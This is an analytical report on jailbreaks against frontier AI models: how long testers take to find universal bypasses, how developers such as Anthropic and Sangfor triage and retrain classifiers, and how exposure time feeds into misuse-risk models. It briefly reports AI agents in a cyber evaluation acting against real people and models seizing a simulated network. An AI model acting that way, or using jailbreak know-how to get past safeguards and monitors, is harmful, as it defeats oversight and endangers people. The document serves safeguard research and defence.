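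OpenAI gave testers this access because it regards jailbreaks as a persistent problem for all AI models and wanted trusted people to find as many as possible before attackers did. It did not present the access as a reason to dismiss the findings. If AISI had spent weeks reading the monitor's reasoning and still found no jailbreaks, that would have been stronger evidence of safety than the same result from testers with an ordinary account.

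OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it considers narrow ones of little use in a cyberattack with many steps. AISI's jailbreaks were universal, worked during long tasks and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, so they were the kind OpenAI considers most dangerous. They are just as serious even if special access made them quicker to find.

### What longer search times prove

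If testers always find something, how long they take is more informative. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes because an already public weakness worked on it. The later one required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

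AISI had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It said the best of them produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The 40-fold increase therefore shows that safeguards took longer to break, and AISI expected that a novice would need far longer than its experts. The extra hours also make it more likely that the attacker will be detected through account monitoring.

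But the comparison covers only two systems and one kind of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI suggests that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a developer can block more of it without annoying legitimate users. Cybersecurity is harder to defend because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions.

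The 2026 results don't extend the trend because they concern cyberattacks, while the seven-hour result concerns biology. AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and often only hours for GPT-5.6. Compared with the biology result, these times might suggest that safeguards had stopped improving, but they might equally reflect good progress in a field where jailbreaks used to take minutes. AISI's access to GPT-5.6 also makes the comparison harder. Only repeated tests of the same kind of misuse, with similar access, would settle the question.

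Search times don't automatically get longer as models improve. Using data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in model capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Safeguard strength seemed to depend mostly on how much effort a developer put in. A developer that invests in safeguards can therefore improve them quickly, but without that investment a new model can be easier to attack than its predecessor.

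Even a reliable figure for search time measures only the effort of finding a jailbreak the first time. If an expert spends seven hours on a jailbreak and posts it online, the next thousand people can use it within minutes. The search may also take less effort as attackers automate more of it, which would make hours of expert work a poor guide to the difficulty of an attack. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

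Finally, finding a jailbreak does not guarantee useful help. In a small trial described in its 2025 report, Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience to write a detailed plan for acquiring a virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model with no safeguards, and a third had a protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better.

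This suggests that the jailbreak damaged the model's answers so badly that they were of little practical use. But each group had only eight people, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same damage. AISI's results support the warning, since its jailbreaks left the models' accuracy almost unchanged. A developer that reports that a jailbreak took a long time to find should therefore also report how good the jailbroken model's answers were.

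### Tests after the GPT-5.6 launch

Later outside tests confirm that safeguards are uneven across models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, attacked four leading models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, reports that the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks.

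Sol's result is consistent with AISI's. A model can resist one team's methods and budget and still have jailbreaks that another team would find, especially if that team has seen the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI also kept changing Sol's safeguards after AISI's early rounds, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. The leaderboard identifies weak models more reliably than strong ones, because a break for under $300 proves that a cheap bypass exists, but a failed attack may have missed one.

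OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol, based on offline tests and red teaming by staff and outsiders. AISI's capacity to test such models was under strain around the time of Astra's release. In August 2026 it had reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations took action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

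Between then and 25 November, AISI published no new test of a hosted model's safeguards against misuse on its blog. The closest was a study of open-weight protein models, whose developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI found this effective, but the protection may not last if someone trains the model further.

AISI's next major result, on 1 December, was about what models can do with their safeguards disabled. AISI built a simulated company network with modern protections and told OpenAI's models to take control of the network's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing.

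The network had no human defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Still, the result matters for interpreting launch tests, because if finding a jailbreak took seven hours on both Astra and Sol, the jailbreak on Astra would be more dangerous.

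## How a fix is made and where it cannot reach

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a developer has to assume that someone will eventually get past its safeguards. To block a jailbreak, the developer has to learn of it, reproduce it, judge how serious it is, retrain a classifier to recognise it, and then test and deploy the new version.

### From a report to a working fix

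A developer can learn of a jailbreak from someone who reports it or from its own monitoring. For the weapons safeguards it introduced in May 2025, Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The reward has to compete with what a criminal would pay, so Anthropic planned to check whether jailbreaks were selling for more. It also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys, and ran a second set of classifiers on past conversations. These classifiers can be slower and more powerful than the ones that screen live answers, because no user is waiting for them.

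The developer then reproduces the attack on its own system. This also guards against attackers who submit misleading examples in the hope that the developer will train on them. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a guardrail, a classifier that businesses place around a language model. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor automated most of its repairs but still has staff confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples before the automated work begins. The paper gives protection against misleading
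 submissions as a reason for keeping staff involved.

Next, the developer decides how urgent the repair is. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), with each level several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
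- how many kinds of task it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

Staff can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak that only helped someone find it would rate 0.

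A jailbreak's rating can also rise. A jailbreak known only to a trusted reporter scores zero for how easily attackers could get it, but the maximum once someone posts it online. A developer that postpones a repair because of a low rating is therefore partly relying on the reporter to keep quiet. The scale also helps in interpreting Anthropic's later statement, in September 2026, that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement leaves open whether Anthropic knew of less severe ones.

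The fix depends on what went wrong. If a classifier doesn't cover a harmful subject, the developer can add the subject to the kind of written rules that *Constitutional Classifiers* describes. If the classifier covers the subject but missed it in an unusual form, it needs examples of that form. In its 2025 plan, Anthropic said it could often make such adjustments in one to ten days, but it allowed weeks or months for attacks that exposed a basic flaw in the defence.

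The training examples have to include harmless requests too, or the classifier may learn to block everything that looks like the attack. For each new threat, Sangfor's system generates about 4,000 examples, split evenly between harmful and harmless. When Ming and colleagues taught the guardrail to block help with gambling, every harmless example was also about gambling, and some discouraged it. The topic alone couldn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the guardrail had to learn what the user wanted.

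After retraining, the developer checks how many attacks the new classifier misses and how many harmless requests it blocks. Sangfor combines both kinds of error into a single score out of 100, called F1. Its system accepts a new version only if that version scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one. The second condition is there because a classifier can get worse at old tasks while it learns a new one.

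Deploying the classifier can take longer than making it. Anthropic reported that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but that deployment might add days. A developer may want to run the new version in the background first, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month with theirs, to see how many ordinary requests it would block. The developer also has to install the fix everywhere it sells the model, including through other companies' cloud services, because attackers can move to whichever product still has the old version.

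Finally, someone outside the company should attack the repaired system. Developers can easily miss this step in the rush to release, as happened when a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

### Learning from one example

A reported jailbreak may be a single conversation, and a classifier trained only on that conversation may learn only its exact wording. Rapid response addresses this problem. The developer asks a language model to write many variants of the reported attack, each aimed at a different harmful request, and then trains the classifier on all of them.

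*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to test the idea. The researchers chose six known attack strategies and three language models, and placed a classifier in front of each model to check requests before the model answered. The defender saw one or a few successful attacks from each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the researchers compared five ways of using them.

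Retraining the classifier worked best. After the defender saw one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by an average of 99.6%. For altered versions of each strategy, which the researchers had prepared and the defender never saw, it fell by 93.6%. Most of the benefit came from adding 1,000 imitations per strategy to the training data. Across both groups of attacks, about 12% succeeded when the classifier trained only on the observed examples, compared with about 1.3% when it also trained on the imitations.

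Each altered attack was a variation on a strategy that the defender had already seen, although the paper calls these attacks "out-of-distribution". The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can learn to recognise variations on a known attack, but not that it would stop a new kind of attack. The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody searched for attacks that the retrained classifier still missed. Attackers who study published defences have repeatedly got past them, sometimes within hours of release.

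### Why relatives are a better test

Peng and colleagues also tested a defence that needs fewer resources, in which a language model wrote text filters to block requests that match certain patterns. After one example of each attack strategy, the filters cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, so a developer that tested only those attacks might have been satisfied. But the filters lost much more of their effectiveness against the altered versions than the retrained classifier did.

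Blocking a reported attack is weaker evidence that a fix works than blocking variants of it. A classifier can block the reported attack every time whether it has memorised the report or learned what makes the attack work, and only tests on unfamiliar versions can distinguish the two. For example, when Anthropic repaired Fable 5, it trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon researchers had reported. A high score against that technique would show only that the classifier could block what it was trained to block. The developer should also expect to face altered versions next, because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working will usually try changing it before giving up.

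Anthropic ran a more realistic test for its May 2025 report. It split about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written to attack its earlier classifiers into an older half and a newer half. It then trained a classifier on machine-written variants of the older attacks and tested it on the newer ones. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting the attacks by date is a good choice because a classifier in real use also trains on past attacks and faces later ones. The test also used attacks written by people, whereas the 2024 experiment used attacks generated by software. But the testers had been trying to beat the old classifiers and had no chance to respond to the new one. Both sets of attacks also came from the same testing programme, so some of the newer attacks may have reused ideas from the older ones. Attacks would probably succeed more often if they came from people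 who had noticed the change and were trying to get around it.

Anthropic expects repeated repairs to make its system stronger over time. It points to earlier experiments in which training a classifier against one category of jailbreak also helped against categories that were not in its training data. It also expects some future attacks to get around its classifiers entirely and to require a different kind of protection.

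### Repairs in commercial use

The clearest evidence from a working product comes from Sangfor, although its own employees co-wrote the paper. Between April and June 2026, the company had to update its guardrail to cover 15 new threats. The automated system handled 14 of them, typically in 16 hours, or 24 when the guardrail needed an extra round of training. Staff spent about two hours on each. The same work had taken 40 to 90 hours by hand.

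Ming and colleagues studied six of these threats in detail, three of them new jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects that the guardrail didn't know. They tested the repairs on customer traffic they had kept out of the training data. For the jailbreak techniques, they also recreated attacks from published research that the guardrail had not trained on. The original guardrail scored between 71 and 82 out of 100 on these attacks, and the final version scored between 92 and 97. The final version's scores on six standard safety tests either improved or stayed almost the same, so training on the new threats had not weakened its general ability.

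The one failure exposes a weakness in rapid response. The language models that write the training examples could not imitate that attack well, and the system passed the problem to staff after two unsuccessful attempts. Variants are of little use unless they resemble what attackers will send, even if a developer can generate a thousand of them in an afternoon.

It is also uncertain how well Sangfor's results would carry over to severe misuse. Its system handles only single requests and single exchanges, while someone seeking help with a weapon would need a long series of answers. The threats in the study included misinformation and help with gambling, and few of the customers' users were experts with weeks to spend on beating one classifier. A developer protecting a frontier model against severe misuse faces fewer but much more persistent attackers.

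Fixing some weaknesses requires a new design as well as new examples. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in Anthropic's previous classifiers over about 695,000 attempts. They counted a weakness as serious if exploiting it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The old design evaluated answers without the requests that led to them, and Anthropic built its newer two-stage system to close this gap.

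Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the finished system. They made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. The rate of discovery was about a quarter of the old figure. But one discovery is too few to measure a rate precisely, and Anthropic had changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. The evidence for a real improvement is good, though its exact size is uncertain.

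### The cost in false positives

A fix that catches more attacks can still make a product worse for ordinary users, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives one million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Requests per day | Blocked | Allowed |
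|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The classifier correctly classifies 99% of both harmful and harmless requests, yet about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. There are nearly 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so the 1% of harmless requests it blocks by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones.

Now suppose the developer makes the classifier stricter, so that it catches 99.5% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless ones. On average it stops one more harmful request every two days, but it also blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests every day. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much damage the extra harmful request could do. If that request asks how to make a nerve agent, many people would accept blocking the additional harmless ones.

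The averages also don't show whether the missed requests are spread across many users or concentrated among a few. The classifier may catch 99% of harmful requests overall and still miss nearly all of those from someone with a working jailbreak. A targeted fix for that jailbreak could therefore reduce risk more than the change in the average suggests.

Good classifiers make far fewer mistakes than the one in the example. At the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, a classifier would block 500 of the million requests. Even if those included all 100 harmful requests, the other 400 blocks, or four out of five, would be mistakes, compared with 10,000 mistakes in the example.

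Retraining can reduce false positives as well as increase them. Before one of its repairs, Sangfor's guardrail blocked 67% of the harmless requests in the test set for a new jailbreak technique, apparently because of their unusual form. Afterwards it blocked less than 2% of them and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. In Anthropic's rapid-response test, however, the share of harmless questions blocked in a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had become more likely to block biology questions in general. Anthropic believed it could reverse much of the increase by training on more examples of advanced but harmless biology.

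Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than earlier models. In biology, it knew that its caution would frustrate many legitimate users but accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

### Weights that someone else holds

None of these repairs changes a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

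A developer that publishes weights therefore has to build its protections into the model before release, and those protections are easy to damage. If the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, users may restore the knowledge through further training or, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, include the information in a request. Another method, unlearning, is meant to erase specific knowledge after training. A small set of examples may be enough to bring the knowledge back, and the model may also infer some of it from related facts it still has.

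The most useful question about an open-weight model is therefore how dangerous it becomes after a skilled attacker has retrained it. OpenAI tried to answer this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested it. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework. It also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version.

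This safety argument doesn't depend on later fixes, because OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards. But it requires OpenAI's attempt to be at least as good as any attacker's will be. Attackers can keep trying for years with better training methods, and OpenAI cannot take the model back if one of them succeeds.

Open models also limit how much a developer can achieve by repairing a hosted one. A company might keep its best model safe for a year by closing every jailbreak within hours, but if another developer then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, an attacker can use that one instead. The repairs would still have given governments and software companies a year to prepare. The further open models trail hosted ones, the more time such repairs can provide.

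Theft has the same effect as publication, except that the developer may not know it has happened. In its 2025 report, Anthropic considered a thief who keeps the stolen model for private use and one who shares an unprotected copy. It judged both unlikely because of its security measures, and added that it would probably notice a widely available copy and try to shut it down. A shutdown might work against a public website, but it would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

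### Conversations that nobody keeps

A developer can usually fix only the failures it can see, but many businesses use AI models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer does not store their conversations. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives. But if a new jailbreak gets past them, the developer has no record to study or to generate variants from.

According to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, when Anthropic released Fable 5 it began keeping every request and answer for 30 days, on every platform that offered the model, and could keep conversations for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists the stated purposes for keeping this data, which include catching new jailbreaks, detecting misuse spread over many requests and reducing false positives.

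The two time limits are poorly suited to finding new jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works well may never trigger a classifier, so the conversations most useful for a repair may be among those that Anthropic deletes after 30 days. If a researcher reports a jailbreak in September, Anthropic may be unable to find out whether anyone used it in July.

Even 30 days was too long for some customers. CX Today relays reports that Microsoft restricted employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the policy, partly to protect confidential information. Banks, hospitals and law firms have similar worries, and some must follow strict rules about who may read their records.

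Anthropic introduced its answer with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which businesses can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated monitors still scan recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen login details. When they find something, they alert the customer, whose staff can investigate without anyone at Anthropic reading the conversation. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

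The arrangement keeps the evidence that a later repair would need, and it probably brings in customers who would otherwise have insisted on storing nothing. It also puts another organisation between the evidence and the people making the repair. A bank that receives an alert has good reason to close a stolen account, but less reason to work out whether the thief used a new jailbreak and send Anthropic the details. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement when a customer would have to share them. If customers rarely do, Anthropic could be good at detecting misuse and still have too few examples for training.

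There was also a gap before the new system was ready. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026, as its help page confirms, and in the meantime gave eligible customers zero data retention on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This returned them to an arrangement that Anthropic had earlier judged inadequate for models this capable. These customers were established businesses and less likely than anonymous users to attack the model themselves. But Anthropic had cited the theft of business customers' login details as one reason for keeping records, and a thief using such an account during the gap would have left much less of a record.

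### Help already given

A fix changes only what the model does afterward, so anyone who has already used a jailbreak to get instructions or working attack code still has them.

How much this matters depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards on the assumption that a person with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon. If so, a repair partway through would leave the project unfinished. The public contest of February 2025 gives this some support. Participants who already had answers to seven of the eight forbidden questions each needed at least three more hours of active work to get the last one, and a jailbreak that needs constant adjustment is easier to interrupt than one that works every time.

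Anthropic was less sure about attackers who need only a little help. Such an attacker might get a good plan in one long session and spend the next few months carrying it out without the model. Anthropic thought this less likely, left such cases out of its main analysis and acknowledged that its protection against them was weaker. Peng and colleagues similarly conclude that rapid response in general works best when each failure does little damage and the developer can repair the system before the damage adds up. They warn against relying on it alone where a single answer could cause substantial harm.

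Cyberattacks can fall into that second group. One answer might reveal an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic's draft scale lets staff raise a jailbreak's rating for such an answer, even if the jailbreak is narrow and unreliable. Closing the jailbreak would stop the next person from finding a flaw the same way, but the first attacker could still exploit the flaw they found. To stop that, the AI developer would need a record of what the model told the attacker, so that it could report the flaw to the software's maker, who could then issue a patch.

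## How long a bypass stays open, and what that does to risk

The harm from a jailbreak depends partly on how long attackers can use it, because a fix cannot take back help a model has already given. Exposure time runs from when a bypass first becomes usable to when a working fix is live. It can start long before the developer hears of the bypass, and it continues if the first fix doesn't work.

### The stages of exposure time

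Exposure time has six stages, and outsiders can observe only some of them.

| Stage | What happens | Can outsiders date it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The bypass is usable, but nobody who would report it has found it, and the developer's monitoring has missed it | The end, if the finder publishes it; rarely the start |
| Reporting | The finder documents the bypass and sends it to the developer | Yes, if the finder publishes the dates |
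| Triage | The developer reproduces the bypass and decides how urgent it is | No |
| Repair | The developer builds and tests a fix | No |
| Rollout | The fix reaches every product that offers the model | Partly, by trying the bypass again |
| Verification | Testers attack the repaired system | Only if the testers or the developer publish the result |

Suppose a criminal finds a jailbreak on 1 March and keeps it secret. A researcher finds the same jailbreak on 20 March and reports it on 22 March. The developer confirms the report the next day, finishes a new classifier on 25 March and has it running everywhere by 28 March. The developer could accurately say it fixed the problem within six days of the report, but the exposure time was 27 days. For the first 19 days, nobody who would have reported the jailbreak knew about it.

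Verifying a fix does not lengthen the exposure if the fix works. But if testers show on 2 April that a small change in wording makes the jailbreak work again, the exposure did not end on 28 March.

A bypass's start date is usually the hardest to establish. It falls between the deployment of the safeguards and the first public post about the bypass, which may be months apart. If the developer has kept past conversations, it can search them for earlier use. Without that search, even the developer may know only how long it took to respond.

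### Published response times

The repair times that Anthropic and Sangfor have reported leave out the time before the developer learns of a bypass. Anthropic's 2025 report includes a forecast that covers some of that time. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its weapons safeguards to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At the upper end, that would be 73 days a year, which could mean twelve jailbreaks that each stay open for about six days or a single one that stays open for more than ten weeks. Someone who needed help every day for two months could finish using the single long-lasting jailbreak but would face repeated interruptions with the twelve shorter ones.

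The forecast is based on Anthropic's red-teaming results and its ability to make quick repairs, not on a count of jailbreaks in use. It also leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep secret. If its output classifiers failed and let harmful answers through, Anthropic planned to treat this as similar to a period with a universal jailbreak, only worse. An ordinary technical fault can therefore create exposure without a clever attacker.

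If Anthropic learned of a change that could seriously weaken its argument for the safeguards, a designated executive had to investigate and take appropriate corrective action within 30 days. Such a change might be a rise in the number of public jailbreaks or evidence that universal jailbreaks were worth more than the company's rewards. The deadline applied to the argument as a whole, so Anthropic did not promise to close each jailbreak within a month.

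OpenAI's account of outside testing for GPT-5.6 mentions a "rapid response team" but does not include the team's response times. Continuous testing could help OpenAI find bypasses sooner, but users would need dates to judge how much sooner.

### A race between the attack and the fix

Whether a response is fast enough depends on how long the attacker needs access to the model. Suppose an attacker starts work on the day a bypass appears and needs *D* days of access, and bypasses stay open for *T* days on average. If fix times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that the bypass outlasts the attack is e^(−D/T). Under this distribution, an unfixed bypass has the same chance of closing tomorrow whether it has been open for a day or a month, and most bypasses close sooner than the average while a few stay open much longer.

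With invented numbers, the chance that the attacker finishes before the fix arrives is:

| Average exposure time | Attack needs 60 days | Attack needs 2 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 days | 5% | 90% |
| 2 days | Almost 0% | 37% |

Cutting the average time a bypass stays open from 20 days to two almost eliminates the slow attack's chance of finishing, but the fast attack, which takes two days, still finishes more than a third of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require an average of about 16 hours, which is how long Sangfor's automated system typically needed just to update the guardrail.

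Real fix times are probably less regular than this. Anthropic's plan, for example, separates quick adjustments from redesigns that take months. Suppose nine out of ten bypasses stay open for two days on average and the tenth for 60 days, which makes the overall average 7.8 days. If all the fix times followed a single exponential distribution with that average, the 60-day attack would succeed about once in 2,200 tries. With the mixture, it succeeds nearly 4% of the time, about 80 times as often, and almost all of that risk comes from the slow repairs. For estimating the risk from slow attacks, a developer's slowest repair times are therefore more useful than its average.

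The calculation also fails when a bypass stays private. If nobody reports a bypass and monitoring misses it, the developer never starts work on a fix. Estimates of *T* based on the developer's repair records will be too low, because those records contain only the bypasses it found.

Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to get lasting help from a private jailbreak. The attacker would have to find it well before everyone else who was looking, including people hoping for a reward. Anthropic calculated that its top reward would pay a skilled tester who needed 50 hours about $520 an hour. A jailbreak for sale on the black market would also have to reach the attacker without reaching anyone who would report it.

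This argument is weaker for jailbreaks that take rare skill to find, because fewer people would rediscover them. But a private jailbreak usually has fewer users than a public one, which is one reason Anthropic includes ease of access in its draft severity scale.

Attackers can also move from one bypass to the next. In the example with a 20-day average, a single bypass has only a 5% chance of staying open for 60 days. But if 12 such bypasses appeared, the chance that at least one would stay open that long would be about 46%. The attacker may not need one long opening, because someone who can save up questions and ask them whenever a bypass works could finish a project through a series of short ones.

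The formula also counts an attacker who loses access on day 59 of a 60-day project as having failed. But that person keeps 59 days of work and may be able to finish with a weaker model or by trial and error. A better estimate of risk has to account for partial progress, how many people try, and how long they persist.

### From red-teaming hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a way to make such an estimate in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards and who wants to show that the expected harm stays below a fixed threshold. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A project counts as an attempt only if it takes the attacker more than two weeks.

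The developer starts by measuring how long it takes an attacker to evade the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps toward one kind of large-scale harm. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, in any order. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. For each red teamer, the developer then plots a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time taken to evade the safeguards.

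Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer evaluates them separately. The main testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team cannot try.

The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards against known jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester with a new jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the next update, whereas a real novice could use only about three answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards during the test whenever a tester has obtained answers to three requests. If working jailbreaks are too rare to show how much these updates help, the developer can make variations of each one and give them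 to different testers.

The next step is the uplift model, which turns the time spent evading safeguards into expected harm. In slightly simplified notation, the yearly risk is:

**Risk = a × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *H* is the expected harm from each success. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after investing time *t*. The integral gives the average chance of success across attackers.

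The developer calculates this risk once for a world without the AI assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift. (The equation printed in the paper for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

Safeguards reduce the risk by making attackers take longer:

**p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)**

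In this equation, *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many requests a novice would make per day with an unprotected assistant, and *E(r)* is the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. An attacker using the protected assistant takes *E(r)* longer to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will have given up by then.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 novices make an attempt each year, and each needs 60 answers from an AI assistant at a rate of three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days, and 50 of the novices would persist that long. If each novice who finishes has a 10% chance of success, the developer should expect five successes a year. Now suppose that evading safeguards adds 40 days and only five novices would persist for the full 60. The expected number falls to 0.5 a year. If 0.2 a year would have succeeded without any AI, the safeguards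 have cut the uplift from 4.8 successes a year to 0.3.

The result depends heavily on how many people would persist. If 20 of the 100 novices would work for 60 days, the protected assistant would lead to two successes a year instead of 0.5. Red teaming cannot show how many would persist, because it measures how long an attack takes, not how patient real attackers are. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert surveys for this estimate and call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

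They also acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but they think developers can choose values that overstate the risk. For example, they assume that the number of attempts per year stays fixed, but a capable assistant might encourage more people to try. The developer would then need a higher value of *a* for the world with the assistant.

### What happens when a universal jailbreak appears

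An estimate made before release can become outdated. The AI Security Institute, whose researchers helped write the paper, expects new ways around safeguards to emerge during deployment and more people to look for them. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer follow three policies:

- It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- It keeps evaluating the safeguards throughout deployment. Red teamers can search for months, look for jailbreaks online and buy them on the dark web with the resources a novice would have.
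- If an evaluation predicts that the risk will cross the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access.

To judge the deployment under the one-month limit, the developer has to estimate both the current risk and how far it could rise over the following month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Clymer and colleagues estimate this rise by simulating many deployments in which novices start projects at random times. On a chosen date, a universal jailbreak appears and the protected assistant becomes as helpful as an unprotected one.

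The simulation preserves the progress of anyone who has already started. Suppose a novice has worked for 50 days and has a 4% chance of success when the jailbreak appears. The simulation finds the day when someone with an unprotected assistant would have had the same 4% chance, perhaps day 12, and the novice continues from there at the faster pace.

In the paper's example, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. Even with unrestricted help, novices need time to complete their projects, so the number of successes doesn't rise immediately. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a one-month response would be fast enough in this example because, even if no repair worked, the developer could restrict access before the risk became too high.

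The time this leaves for discovery depends on when the month begins. In the main argument, it begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the developer could take up to two months to notice the jailbreak. In a footnote, however, the month covers both noticing the risk and reducing it. The authors call the one-month figure arbitrary and recommend that developers respond as quickly as they can and practise doing so before release.

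The three-month result also depends on the example's settings, which the paper leaves to an accompanying website. The simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. A widely shared jailbreak could easily attract more people, which would bring the date forward.

The simulated jailbreak also stays open until the end of the run. The simulation can therefore show how long a developer has to respond, but not how much risk remains after a repair. Estimating that remaining risk would require modelling people who keep what they learned from one jailbreak and use it with the next. Even if a developer met the one-month limit every time, a patient attacker could still make progress before each repair.

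The biggest limitation is that some attacks can finish before a fix arrives. A fix guaranteed within 30 days will interrupt an attack that needs 60 days of access, but an attack that needs two days can be over before the developer has finished triage. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such cases as an open question.

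### Slow attacks and fast ones

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI makes separate assumptions about how attackers would use the model in biology and in cybersecurity. In biology, it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps, so frequent refusals or account bans would slow the attacker down. OpenAI is therefore less worried about a single answer that gets past one layer of protection.

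OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis, and it is most plausible for novices. If an experiment fails, a novice has to return with new questions and needs a working bypass each time. The assumption is less reassuring for OpenAI's other main biological scenario, in which the model helps an expert create or modify a known threat, because an expert may already be able to do most of the work and need help with only one difficult step.

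OpenAI assumes that serious help with a cyberattack requires "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns", in which the model acts, checks the result and decides what to do next. It argues that if each turn needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the attacker's costs would rise exponentially. OpenAI therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks.

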